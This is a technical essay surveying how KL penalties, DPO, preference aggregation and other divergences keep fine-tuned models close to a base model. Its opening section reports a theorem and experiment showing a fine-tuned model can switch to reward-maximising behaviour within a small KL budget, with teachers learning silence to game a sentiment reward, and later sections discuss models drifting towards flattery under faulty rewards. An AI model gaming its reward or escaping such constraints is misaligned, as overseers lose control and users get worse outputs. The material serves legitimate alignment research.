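Suppose people never take some action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a 1% chance because of uncertainty. A fine-tuned model that also takes the action 1% of the time can have zero KL from the imitator, but its KL from the people is infinite.

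The main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced its training data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that fits the data, there is another that behaves identically until some simple event occurs for the first time, and then maximises reward. Both fit the data equally well, so if the second is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight. A fine-tuned model can then switch to the second program's behaviour at a KL of at most 13.9 nats, whatever the people being imitated would have done. This limit stays the same however long the model runs, while the extra reward keeps accumulating. With more training data, the remaining unprecedented events become more complex, but according to the theory this happens extraordinarily slowly.

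Cohen and colleagues tested a modest version of this with Mixtral-8x7B, then a strong open model. The trained model played a teacher, the base model played the student, and the reward was a sentiment model's score of how positive the student's replies were. They limited the KL over a whole conversation to 10 or 20. The teachers learned to say nothing. Silence tended to produce an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost nothing to the KL. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations better 85% of the time at the limit of 10 and 89% at 20. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit, so a low KL per token is a poor sign of safety.

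This result shows that a divergence of 10 leaves room for a complete change of behaviour. As the team acknowledges, it doesn't test the theorem, because nobody can run the ideal imitator and silence was a simple habit rather than a scheme for maximising reward. The team proposes using a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people gives it, and asks for help with whatever probability is left over. With high probability, KL from such an imitator is never less than KL from the people, but no one knows how to build one efficiently.

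### Tempering the base model as well

Ordinary tilting always trusts the base model's probabilities as they stand. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, by Wang and colleagues, adds a second setting, an exponent α on the base model:

p(x) ∝ p_base(x)^α · exp(λ r(x)).

At α = 1 this is p*. A larger α gives more weight to the base model's preferences, and α = 0 gives them none. Suppose the base model favours a right answer over a wrong one by 4 to 1, and a faulty reward scores the wrong one higher by 1. At λ = 1, the right answer has a probability of 60% with α = 1 and 85% with α = 2.

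The team tuned both settings on 200 science questions with known answers and tested them on about 4,000 others. The questions were multiple choice, so the team could sample the target exactly. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, got 63.4% right by itself, or 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. The team then added an artificial reward whose accuracy they could set. Following the reward alone did very badly when the reward was poor, while the tuned combination generally beat both the model and the reward. When the reward's accuracy was 40% or below, about the level of guessing, the best non-negative λ with α fixed at 1 was zero. When the team allowed negative values, the best λ was negative, because a reward that is wrong often enough is evidence against whatever it favours.

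A second test pooled the scores of four language models on school mathematics problems. When Gemma-3-1B generated the candidate answers, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best version of best-of-n. When the strongest of the four models generated them, best-of-n was slightly ahead, at 84.5% to 84.3%. The method helps when someone can check a few hundred answers. The first test, though, had at most five possible answers per science question, so there were no rare, extreme outputs that a strong tilt could favor.

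### Shaping the reward on purpose

Another proposal is to deliberately give the model a reward that differs from the user's true values. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a base model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. As in the earlier two-output model, tilting by these values at β = 1 gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, for an average utility of 1.23. Tilting by rewards of 0 and 3 instead gives the neutral answer 69% of the time and raises the average utility to 1.69. Using the user's true values as the reward is therefore suboptimal when the base model favors the answer the user values less.

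That is right, but the comparison holds β fixed. Rewards of 0 and 3 at β = 1 have the same effect as the honest values at β = 1/3. Exact tilts by the honest reward lie on the reward–KL frontier, so no reshaped reward can give the user more utility at the same divergence.

Suppose instead that the reward must lie between 0 and B, so tilting can multiply the odds of any output by at most exp(B/β). The paper models this as a Stackelberg game, in which the provider commits to a reward and the model responds with the corresponding tilt. The best reward is B for every output whose utility exceeds a threshold and 0 for every output below it, where the threshold equals the average utility of the tilted model's outputs. This is close to a quantiliser, since the tilt raises the probability of all outputs above the threshold by the same factor.

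It also does well with the faulty reward in the flattery example, up to a point. With B/β = 4, good and flattering answers are both above the threshold, and the average true value is 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the best plain tilt in the table. With B/β = 10, the threshold rises above the good answers, so only flattery gets the reward, and the average true value drops to −0.95.

The team used a smoothed threshold to steer Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct at sampling time. In the four settings that used one common steering method, the average reward rose from 3.23 to 3.33, 3.26 to 3.40, 1.87 to 2.04 and 2.97 to 3.29. GPT-4 judged the shaped outputs at least as good as the unshaped ones 67% of the time on average. That figure includes ties, so it is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. Simply cutting off high rewards was less reliable, and in one setting it did worse than no shaping.

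### β as trust in the reward

A defender of the tilted distribution can reply that most of these failures come from choosing β too small. In the Bayesian interpretation, a large β means the reward counts as weak evidence. Korbak and colleagues note that β can be absorbed into the reward, so choosing β is part of specifying the reward.

In the Gaussian example, when value and error have equal variance, half of any unusual score is error on average, so the best estimate of V is r/2. Tilting by that estimate at β = 0.5 is the same as tilting by the raw score at β = 1, so doubling β corrects exactly for a reward that is half noise. Aouad and colleagues' theory uses a best estimate of this kind. The estimate's average always equals the average true value, so optimising it harder never does harm in expectation. The science questions also support the defence, since the best λ shrank to zero as the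 reward became worthless.

But a single β scales every score by the same factor. With heavy-tailed error, a moderately high score is evidence that V is high, while an enormous one is almost certainly a mistake, so the best estimate of V falls back towards the average. No choice of β turns the raw score into that estimate. In the flattery example, we should fully trust a score of 1 and disregard a score of 2. A larger β only keeps the model away from the scores of 2 by giving up much of the available improvement.

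The reward model's own scores can't show how far to trust them, because they keep rising whether or not they are reliable. A developer therefore needs a few hundred outputs with reliable ratings, as in HedgeTune and the tempering experiments, or at least a limit on KL that reflects how much preference data the reward model was trained on.

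## Whose preferences the tilted distribution represents

A reward model gives each answer only one score, even when people disagree about which answer is better. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. Neither group has made a mistake, so better data can't resolve the disagreement, and neither can a reward model that predicts every human comparison correctly. Such splits are common. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two large projects with trained raters. The problem mostly concerns what Lambert calls preference fine-tuning, the training stage that deals with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

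### From votes to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model turns such votes into rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ).

The difference in reward is therefore the logarithm of the odds of the vote. For a 60/40 vote it is ln(60/40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. This gives the reward a natural unit, in which tilting with β = 1 multiplies the base model's odds by the odds of the vote. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

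| Base model gives A | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 60% | 69% | 99% |

Only the even base with β = 1 reproduces the vote, though other settings can match a single vote by coincidence, such as β = 2 with a base share of 55%. Xiao and colleagues point out that for complete responses, an even base would have to give every valid response the same probability, which no language model does. In the last row, the base model already matches public opinion, yet tilting it towards public opinion moves it away.

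Whether a small β is a distortion depends on why the raters disagreed. Suppose A is simply better and each rater notices this 60% of the time. Ten independent raters who all chose A would then justify multiplying the odds of A over B by 1.5¹⁰, as β = 0.1 does. But if 40% of people really prefer B, the same β almost eliminates their answer. The Bradley–Terry model fits both cases equally well, so the comparisons alone can't determine which β is right.

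### Multiplying two opinions

Vojnovic and Yun describe the tilt as logarithmic pooling, a rule for combining several probability distributions by multiplying them, each raised to a power that serves as its weight. One distribution is the base model, with weight 1. The other is proportional to exp(r(x)), with weight 1/β. (GRPO combines the two by a different rule.)

Multiplying two distributions makes sense when they are independent evidence about the same question. If the base model gives A 10% and the raters give it 60%, the average is 35%, but the tilt at β = 1 gives 14%. When both distributions favor the same option, the result favors it more strongly than either does, as in the last row of the table. That would be reasonable if the base model and the raters had reached 60% independently, but pre-training data and ratings both come from people and often reflect the same tastes.

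The double counting happens because the weights add up to more than 1. Adding an entropy bonus of strength 1 to the usual objective changes the weights to β/(1 + β) and 1/(1 + β), which add up to 1. If the base model gives a response 60% probability and people prefer it by a 60/40 vote, the result is then 60% at any β. β only affects the result when the two distributions differ, by setting how much weight each one gets.

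### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method by which Rafailov and colleagues fit a language model directly to comparisons, puts β log(p(x)/p_base(x)) in place of the reward, since Z cancels. For a preferred answer x⁺ and a rejected answer x⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β log[ p(x⁺)/p_base(x⁺) ] − β log[ p(x⁻)/p_base(x⁻) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With an even base, a 60/40 vote and β = 0.1, this loss is lowest when the model gives A 98% of the time. The probability ratios then correctly predict that 40% of people prefer B, although the model gives B only 2% of the time.

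If every rater who compared two answers chose the same one, the loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever β is. When only one person has judged each pair, every pair in the data meets this condition.

The DPO loss constrains the model only on answers in the data, although *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss because p_base appears in the formula. Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often and raters compare only those two. At β = 1, a 60/40 vote gives target probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and gives a third answer half the time, has the same loss. If the base model never gives that third answer, the model's KL divergence from the base model is infinite.

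*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger version, in which the penalised objective can be minus infinity even when the rewards implied by DPO are almost exact on the base model's own answers. It shows that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the base model, from which the data is drawn, gives every possible response a probability of at least 1/C for some constant C. With global coverage, the shortfall in the objective is at most proportional to C times the typical reward error. Language models do give every text some probability, but a single response with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ makes C at least 10⁵⁰, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

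Reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model needs less coverage, because it measures the KL on the model's own outputs. If rewards lie between −R and R, the optimum has a KL of at most 2R/β from the reference model, so coverage matters only for models within that distance. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also argues that a fixed dataset is unlikely to cover enough for the strongest models.

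When Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, DPO ended at a KL of 69 from the base model. Adding an explicit KL penalty on the model's own samples reduced this to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%. The penalty helps in practice, but it also changes the target, because with full coverage the DPO loss alone is lowest at p* and the penalty moves the optimum closer to the base model.

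### Matching the vote

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the base model gives one of two answers almost no probability, and the answer still has almost none after tilting, however people voted. They generated pairs of responses with two older language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The base model usually gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preference probabilities were much more even.

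This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it appears, because it comes from comparing pairs of texts, and many texts can express the same opinion. Suppose a model expresses one view in ten short texts with probability 5% each, and the opposite view in a million long texts with probability 0.00005% each. Each view then comes up half the time, but each short text is 100,000 times more likely than each long one. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length cause much of the imbalance.

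Their remedy is to aim for the distribution proportional to exp(r(x)), which gives any two answers the same odds as the vote. They look for a regulariser R that makes this distribution maximise the average of r(x) + R(p(x)). At the maximum, r plus the derivative of p·R(p) must be the same for every answer. The target has r = log p + constant, so the derivative of p·R(p) must be −log p + constant, and integrating gives

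R(p) = −log p + C₁ + C₂/p.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add only a constant to the average, which leaves −log p. So preference matching uses an entropy bonus of strength exactly 1 and no penalty for diverging from the base model.

Without the base model, readable text has no advantage over nonsense strings, which are far more numerous. On OPT-1.3B, this method produced garbled text with a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely choices for each token) of 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary training. Even among sensible texts, the probability of saying something depends on how many ways there are to say it. If A and B have one wording each and A gets 60% of the probability, adding a second, equally good wording of A raises A's total to 75%.

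Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only where the base probability is above a threshold, and use the ordinary KL term elsewhere. They set the threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 in their experiments. At most three complete responses could each have a probability of 0.3, so they presumably applied the threshold to single tokens, whereas the theorem concerns complete responses.

The KL divergence between the model's split and the reward model's split within pairs of responses measures how well the two match. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still a poor match, since a model that always gave one answer when people were evenly divided would score 0.69. Average response length also rose from 108 to 254 tokens, and because the measure compares individual texts, this could account for part of the improvement.

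### Nash learning from human feedback

A single score per answer cannot represent every pattern of votes. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) consider three equally large groups, each indifferent between the answers except for one pair. One group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Indifferent people split evenly, so two thirds of the votes favor 2 over 1, 1 over 3, and 3 over 2, a cycle that no three scores can reproduce.

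The fitted scores then depend on which pairs the raters saw. If they compared only 1 with 3 and 3 with 2, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that 80% of people prefer 1 to 2, when only a third do.

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model that takes two answers and estimates how many people prefer one to the other. It then looks for a language model whose answers no competing model can beat on average. With a KL penalty, this game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

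p(x) = p_base(x) exp( E_{y∼p}[ P(x preferred to y) ] / β ) / Z.

If the reward is an answer's average win rate against the model's own answers, it changes as the model does. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the resulting tilted distribution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics for players who choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always.

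The equilibrium does not generally reproduce the vote either. With two answers, A's win rate exceeds B's by the share of people who prefer A minus one half, or 0.1 for a 60/40 vote. If the base model is equally likely to give either answer, the equilibrium model gives A 52% of the time at β = 1 and 73% at β = 0.1. A β of 0.25 would reproduce the 60/40 vote, but a 90/10 vote would need a β of 0.18.

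Munos and colleagues argue that Nash learning reflects diverse preferences better. If one of the three groups is slightly smaller, their equilibrium still gives each answer about a third of the time, while maximising a Bradley–Terry reward always gives the same answer. But neither method in this comparison includes the KL penalty. If the groups are 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of people, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores differ by at most about 0.04, so tilting a uniform base distribution at β = 0.1 still produces all three answers, 40%, 27% and 33% of the time.

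When one answer beats every other by majority, Nash learning without a penalty always gives that answer, even if the majority is only 51%. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) regard this as a natural requirement and show that it still holds when the preference model has errors, as long as the errors don't reverse any majority. They also prove that no smooth payoff computed from pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen split among answers, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Nash learning therefore handles cyclic preferences better than it handles the neglect of minority preferences.

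### Specifying the mixture directly

Developers who know what proportions they want can train for them. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) looks for the model with the smallest KL(p ‖ p_base) among those that meet a chosen average, such as A in 60% of outputs. The solution is again a tilt, but the target determines the size of the reward. If the base model gives A 10% of the time, reaching 60% requires a reward of ln 13.5 = 2.60 for A at β = 1.

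In stories by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model from Google, only 18% of lawyers were women. Smith and colleagues trained it towards equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Their better method left less than a third as much imbalance as an earlier technique, but it moved the model further from the base model. Of six professions not used in training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced. The researchers chose equal numbers as the target. They could instead have used the actual share of women in each profession, which was 41% for American lawyers in 2024, but neither target comes from readers' preferences.

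The same method made six kinds of wild animal more equally common in an image model's output. The total variation distance from equal shares (half the sum of the absolute differences) fell from 0.306 to 0.101. But afterward about 8% of the pictures showed animals that were not wildlife, and some blended two species.

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) combines target proportions with a reward for correct answers. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt, sorts them into categories, and gives extra reward to categories below their target share. In the simplest version, the extra reward is the target share minus the observed share. If each of five languages has a 20% target, a language used in 8 of 16 solutions gets −0.30 and one used once gets +0.14.

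The team trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. When trained on correctness alone, the model came to favour Chinese on one set of mathematics problems, Spanish on another and Python on the programming problems, though nobody had asked for any of these. With MaD-RL, it used the languages in nearly equal shares on all three sets, but its accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with correctness alone. Part of that gap may come from using languages in which the model is weaker.

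Both methods need categories that a program can recognise, and both have trouble with rare ones. In MaD-RL, a language missing from a group of samples gets no reward, and in some runs a requested language fell below 2% of outputs. Kulkarni and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model on examples in all five languages, because it otherwise wrote nearly everything in English or Python.

### The case for the majority answer

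A product that serves one answer at a time may please more users by always giving the answer the majority prefers. If 60% of users prefer A and the rest prefer B, always giving A pleases 60% of them, while giving A 60% of the time and B otherwise pleases 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 52%. For a 90/10 split, the figures are 90% and 82%. Always giving A fails the same minority every time, but asking users what they want, or using what they have already said, is a better remedy than drawing answers at random. Each prompt has its own tilted distribution, so a preference stated in the prompt can change the answer without any change to β.

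A single reply can also represent a disagreement by describing it. Xiao and colleagues motivate matching with the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know whether its customers favour one by 90% to 10% or the other by 80% to 20%. A model that recommended the vegan dish in one conversation out of five would match an 80/20 split, but the chain would learn much more from a reply that gave the percentages.

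A model should not give a false answer 40% of the time just because 40% of people believe it. Xiao and colleagues require a model to match the proportions of people's preferences only for prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion.

The case for matching is strongest when people use many outputs together, for example to simulate a survey or to generate training data for another model. In these cases, nobody relies on a single output as the answer, and leaving out what 40% of people prefer would distort the collection.

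## Other ways of keeping a model close to its base

The exponential in the tilted distribution comes from the reverse-KL penalty. With the same reward but a different penalty, the optimum may multiply base probabilities by a factor that grows much more slowly with the reward, or it may change the outputs themselves instead of reweighting them.

### From penalty to reweighting

Write w(x) = p(x)/p_base(x) for the factor by which fine-tuning multiplies an output's probability. An f-divergence is the base model's average of f(w), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The objective becomes

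J(p) = Σ p_base(x) [ w(x) r(x) − β f(w(x)) ],

and the new probabilities must still sum to one. At the optimum, a little extra probability has to be worth the same wherever it goes. So r(x) − β f′(w(x)) equals one constant, Λ, for every output that keeps any probability. Tang solves this for the factor:

w(x) = (f′)⁻¹( (r(x) − Λ)/β ).

| Penalty | f(w) | Factor w(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | w log w | exp(r/β) / Z |
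| Forward KL | −log w | β / (Λ − r) |
| Chi-squared | ½(w − 1)² | 1 + (r − Λ)/β, or 0 if that is negative |

The chi-squared factor is linear in the reward wherever it is positive. If every factor is positive, Λ is the base model's average reward. In the three-output example (base probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, rewards 0, 1 and 1), that average is 0.3. At β = 0.5, the failure gets a factor of 0.4 and each success a factor of 2.4, which gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.48 and 0.24. Reverse KL gives nearly the same probabilities, 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25. At β = 0.3, the failure's factor is zero and the result is exactly the filtered model, which the KL tilt only approaches as β goes to zero.

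The difference between the two penalties grows with the range of rewards, R. Under a chi-squared penalty, an output's probability can be at most 1 + R/β times its base probability, because this ratio is at most 1 for some output and differs by at most R/β between any two outputs. Under reverse KL, the limit is exp(R/β). At R/β = 10, the limit is 11 for chi-squared and about 22,000 for reverse KL.

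As Tang points out, the normalizing constant factors out only with reverse KL. With the other penalties, the odds between two outputs depend on everything else the base model might produce. At β = 0.5, a chi-squared penalty multiplies the odds of passing by 6 if the base model passes 30% of the time, but removes failures if it passes 60% of the time. The KL tilt multiplies the odds by 7.4 in both cases. Anyone using a chi-squared penalty therefore has to find the normalizing constant, Λ, separately for each prompt.

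### Chi-squared and errors in the reward

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to stop over-optimisation and that chi-squared is the right replacement. Their argument starts from the reward model's error e(x). A reward model learns from the base model's outputs, so e is usually small there. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the fine-tuned model's outputs is at most

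E_p|e| ≤ √(1 + 2χ²) · √( E_base[e²] ),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base model. If the typical error on base outputs is 0.1 and the divergence is 4, the average error after fine-tuning can't exceed 0.3. A small KL divergence gives no such assurance, as the heavy-tailed examples showed.

One of their examples has four answers. A safe answer has base probability ½ and reward ½. Two rare answers each have base probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data, and their true rewards are 1 and 0. The fourth answer has reward 0. There is a fair chance that the data contain neither rare answer, and the reward model may then swap their rewards. The targets for n = 100 are as follows.

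| β | KL: safe answer | KL: wrong rare answer | Chi-squared: safe answer | Chi-squared: wrong rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 2% | 75% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 94% | 6% |

The same β can constrain the model by different amounts under the two penalties, so comparing the best entry in each column is fairer. The KL tilt puts at most 83% on the safe answer at any β. The chi-squared target reaches 98% and stays above 90% over a wide range of β. With more data, a well-tuned KL penalty also does well in this small example, so Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate example to show that the KL penalty can do poorly at every β.

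The result is similar in the flattery example. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared target gives good answers 98% of the time and flattering ones 2%, for an average true value of 0.96, compared with 0.48 for the best KL tilt in the earlier table. The chi-squared target also exists for some heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, no KL tilt exists, but the chi-squared target does because the error has finite variance.

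All this protection depends on the errors being rare under the base model. If flattering answers were as common as good ones there, they would outnumber the good ones under every f-divergence penalty, because a higher-scoring answer never has its base probability multiplied by a smaller factor.

The chi-squared penalty alone doesn't work with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), because DPO has to recover the reward from the probability ratio, which is impossible for outputs whose ratio is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL term to the penalty, which makes f′(w) = w + log w. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), replaces log w with w + log w in the DPO loss and clips the resulting reward differences.

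Huang and colleagues prove that the trained model's true reward falls short of any competitor's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n). Here C is 1 + 2χ² for the competitor, so the bound is smaller for competitors that the data cover well. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a network that can represent the optimum and a β suited to the competitor. They know of no way to choose that β from data. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for rewards that span a range of 5. They say this factor is a feature of the Bradley–Terry model and appears in all the earlier work too. They also prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee from a fixed dataset when preferences may be cyclic, as in Nash learning.

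Their experiments are small. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise posts, and GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, a standard set-up for DPO, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to bad settings. This is partly because the mixed penalty is stronger at the same β, and the χPO models did stay closer to the base model in KL.

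Later theory is more favorable to KL. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that an algorithm with a KL penalty also needs the data to cover only one good policy, provided it is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers reward estimates that are uncertain. The amount of data needed then grows in proportion to that policy's coverage ratio, and a lower bound shows that this is unavoidable. If the penalty's f is strongly convex, the amount of data needed does not depend on coverage. Chi-squared meets this condition because its f″ is 1 everywhere. For reverse KL, f″ = 1/w, so the penalty's curvature shrinks as an output becomes more over-represented, which is where reward errors do the most damage.

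Chi-squared also has an advantage at sampling time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives an algorithm designed to sample from the chi-squared target without training. In best-of-n, drawing more candidates also means optimising harder, whereas this algorithm lets the user set the number of candidates and β separately. Because the factors are capped, rejection sampling needs an average of at most 1 + R/β base samples for each one it keeps, once Λ is known. When R/β = 25, that limit is 26 samples, compared with 72 billion for the KL tilt.

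The same cap hurts when the reward is right and good outputs are rare. Suppose the base model passes a reliable check 0.1% of the time. At β = 0.25, a chi-squared penalty raises the pass rate to 0.5%, while the KL tilt raises it to 5%. So chi-squared seems best suited to learning from a fixed set of human comparisons, and poorly suited to hard problems with an automatic check. For such problems, *The Choice of Divergence* reports that forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties raised both single-try accuracy and pass@k in mathematics and SQL.

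Other f-divergences pose a further problem for diffusion models. The control theory behind Adjoint Matching relies on the divergence adding up step by step along a path, which KL does and other f-divergences do not. Tang works around this by dropping Λ, normalising afterwards, and using the result to define a new reward for ordinary KL control. For forward KL, however, this gives factors proportional to 1/r, which make higher-reward outputs less likely.

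### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

A Wasserstein penalty measures how far samples have to travel. Pair each base sample with a sample from the new distribution in whatever way makes the average squared distance smallest. That smallest average is W₂², the squared Wasserstein distance, and the objective is

E_p[ r(x) ] − β · W₂²(p, p_base).

*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* proves that the optimum sends each base sample y to

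T(y) = argmax_x [ r(x) − β‖x − y‖² ].

The objective averages over pairs, and no constraint ties one sample's destination to another's, so the trade-off between reward and distance can be optimised separately for each sample. Optimisation theorists call T a proximal map.

The paper illustrates this with a base model that has two equal clusters on a line, centred at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and a reward of −0.15(x − 2)². With a Wasserstein penalty of strength 0.15, the best destination for a point y is halfway between y and 2, so T(y) = 1 + y/2. This strength is not comparable with a β for KL, because it multiplies a squared distance. The table compares the result with the KL tilt at β = 1.

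| | Base model | KL tilt | Wasserstein optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cluster: centre | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Left cluster: share of samples | 50% | 11% | 50% |
| Right cluster: centre | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average reward | −1.27 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| KL from base | 0 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| W₂² from base | 0 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

The two optima have similar rewards but very different distributions. The KL tilt nearly empties the left cluster, while the Wasserstein optimum moves all of that cluster's samples to around 0. Only 1.6% of base samples lie within 0.5 of zero, compared with 42% after Wasserstein alignment. The KL tilt is closer to the base in KL divergence, and the Wasserstein optimum is closer in Wasserstein distance.

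Whether the move to 0 is good depends on what a sample there represents. If the line represents the brightness of a picture, a sample at 0 is a picture of medium brightness, which does no harm. If the clusters are cats and dogs, it may be a blend of the two. A Wasserstein penalty lacks KL's guarantee that outputs the base model never produces stay impossible, but it preserves the mix of clusters much better, which is roughly what Beyler and Bach wanted for their two clusters.

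Concave rewards can make KL tilting intractable, but they are easy to handle with a squared-distance penalty. If r is concave, then r(x) − β‖x − y‖² has a single peak, which standard convex optimisation can find for one sample at a time. This avoids having to estimate Z or determine the relative weights of distant modes.

The partition problem shows how the difficulty disappears. If +1 and −1 stand for the two groups, a sample that puts every number in the earlier list, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, in the first group is all +1s. With a weak penalty, the proximal map moves it almost exactly to −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The weighted sum is now almost zero, so the reward is nearly perfect, but the 2s are half in each group and the other numbers are split three to one. The proximal map is easy to compute because it allows such fractional assignments. If each number had to go wholly into one group, computing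 the map would be hard, as finding a real partition is.

A convex reward, which curves upwards, may increase in many directions from a sample. The paper proves that finding the best direction can be as hard as the maximum-cut problem (splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the split), even when the reward is quadratic. If the reward depends on only a few directions and is not too steep, a grid search over those directions works whether or not the reward is convex, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of directions.

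A squared distance between pixels also gives weak protection against errors in a learned reward. Small pixel changes can fool an image classifier, and following the gradient of a reward network a short distance is a standard way to find such changes. The approach therefore makes most sense for continuous outputs when the reward is trustworthy and the distance reflects meaningful differences between outputs. There is no obvious way to apply it to text.

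### Wasserstein-tilted flow maps

*WTF?!* builds a training method on this idea. It does not use W₂ from the base model's outputs, because the optimum would then be a second map to run after the base model. Its cost is the effort needed to steer the base flow, starting from the noise:

E[ r(X₁) − β ∫₀¹ ½‖u_t(X_t)‖² dt ], with dX_t/dt = v_base + u.

The penalty is zero for an endpoint that the base flow reaches by itself, so it depends on what the base model has learned as well as on distance. The paper proves that each starting noise again moves to its own best compromise between reward and penalty, and that the problem is the limit of the usual stochastic control problem, after rescaling, as the noise goes to zero. This is the same kind of noiseless problem as in Guo and colleagues' version of Adjoint Matching, so the optimum again has no general formula. The relative probability of two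 outputs with equal rewards can differ from what it was under the base model.

The speed comes from flow maps, networks that jump from any time s to any later time t in one evaluation. Training repeats four steps:

1. Jump from fresh noise to a half-finished sample at a random time, and from there to a finished picture, using a frozen copy of the model.
2. Estimate the sample's value as the reward minus β times the remaining effort, with the effort measured at one random later time.
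3. Train the control to match the gradient of that value, divided by β.
4. Train the jumps to stay consistent with the new velocity.

Ordinary methods have to simulate every step of every path to get the same information. Under smoothness conditions, each exact update improves the objective until the control is optimal. The large experiments instead use the reward's gradient at the finished picture without carrying it back through the jump. This change improved both reward and diversity, but the proof does not cover it.

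On ImageNet-256, a standard set of small pictures sorted by class, each method had about five hours on eight H100 chips to raise the preference score HPSv2. Using one network evaluation per picture, the new method raised HPSv2 from 0.214 to 0.319, while the next-best method, VFM, reached 0.307 with the same diversity. But VFM did better on both preference models that neither method had trained on, scoring 0.860 on ImageReward against the new method's 0.612, which may mean that some of the new method's extra HPSv2 was over-optimisation.

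The results for text-to-image generation, again with HPSv2 as the reward, are stronger.

| Method | Network evaluations | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0.255 | 0.665 | 0.426 |
| Base model | 50 | 0.274 | 0.997 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50 | 0.303 | 1.210 | 0.250 |
| Adjoint Matching | 50 | 0.357 | 1.380 | 0.210 |
| Wasserstein-tilted | 4 | 0.401 | 1.383 | 0.250 |
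| Wasserstein-tilted | 50 | 0.398 | 1.416 | 0.217 |

At 50 evaluations, the new method beats Adjoint Matching on all three measures, and four evaluations are enough for nearly the same scores. However, moving samples instead of reweighting them did not prevent a loss of diversity, which fell from 0.426 to 0.250 at four evaluations.

The new method reached the peak HPSv2 of Adjoint Matching with 47 times less computation, and that of Flow-GRPO with 280 times less. Those figures leave out the computation needed to turn an ordinary flow model into a flow map. The methods also have different targets, so the figures measure how quickly each one raises the reward, not how well it solves its own problem. The paper's one-dimensional comparison, where exact transport reaches a higher reward than exact KL tilting, has a similar limitation. It uses the same reward scale for both, and a smaller β would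 also raise the reward under KL tilting.

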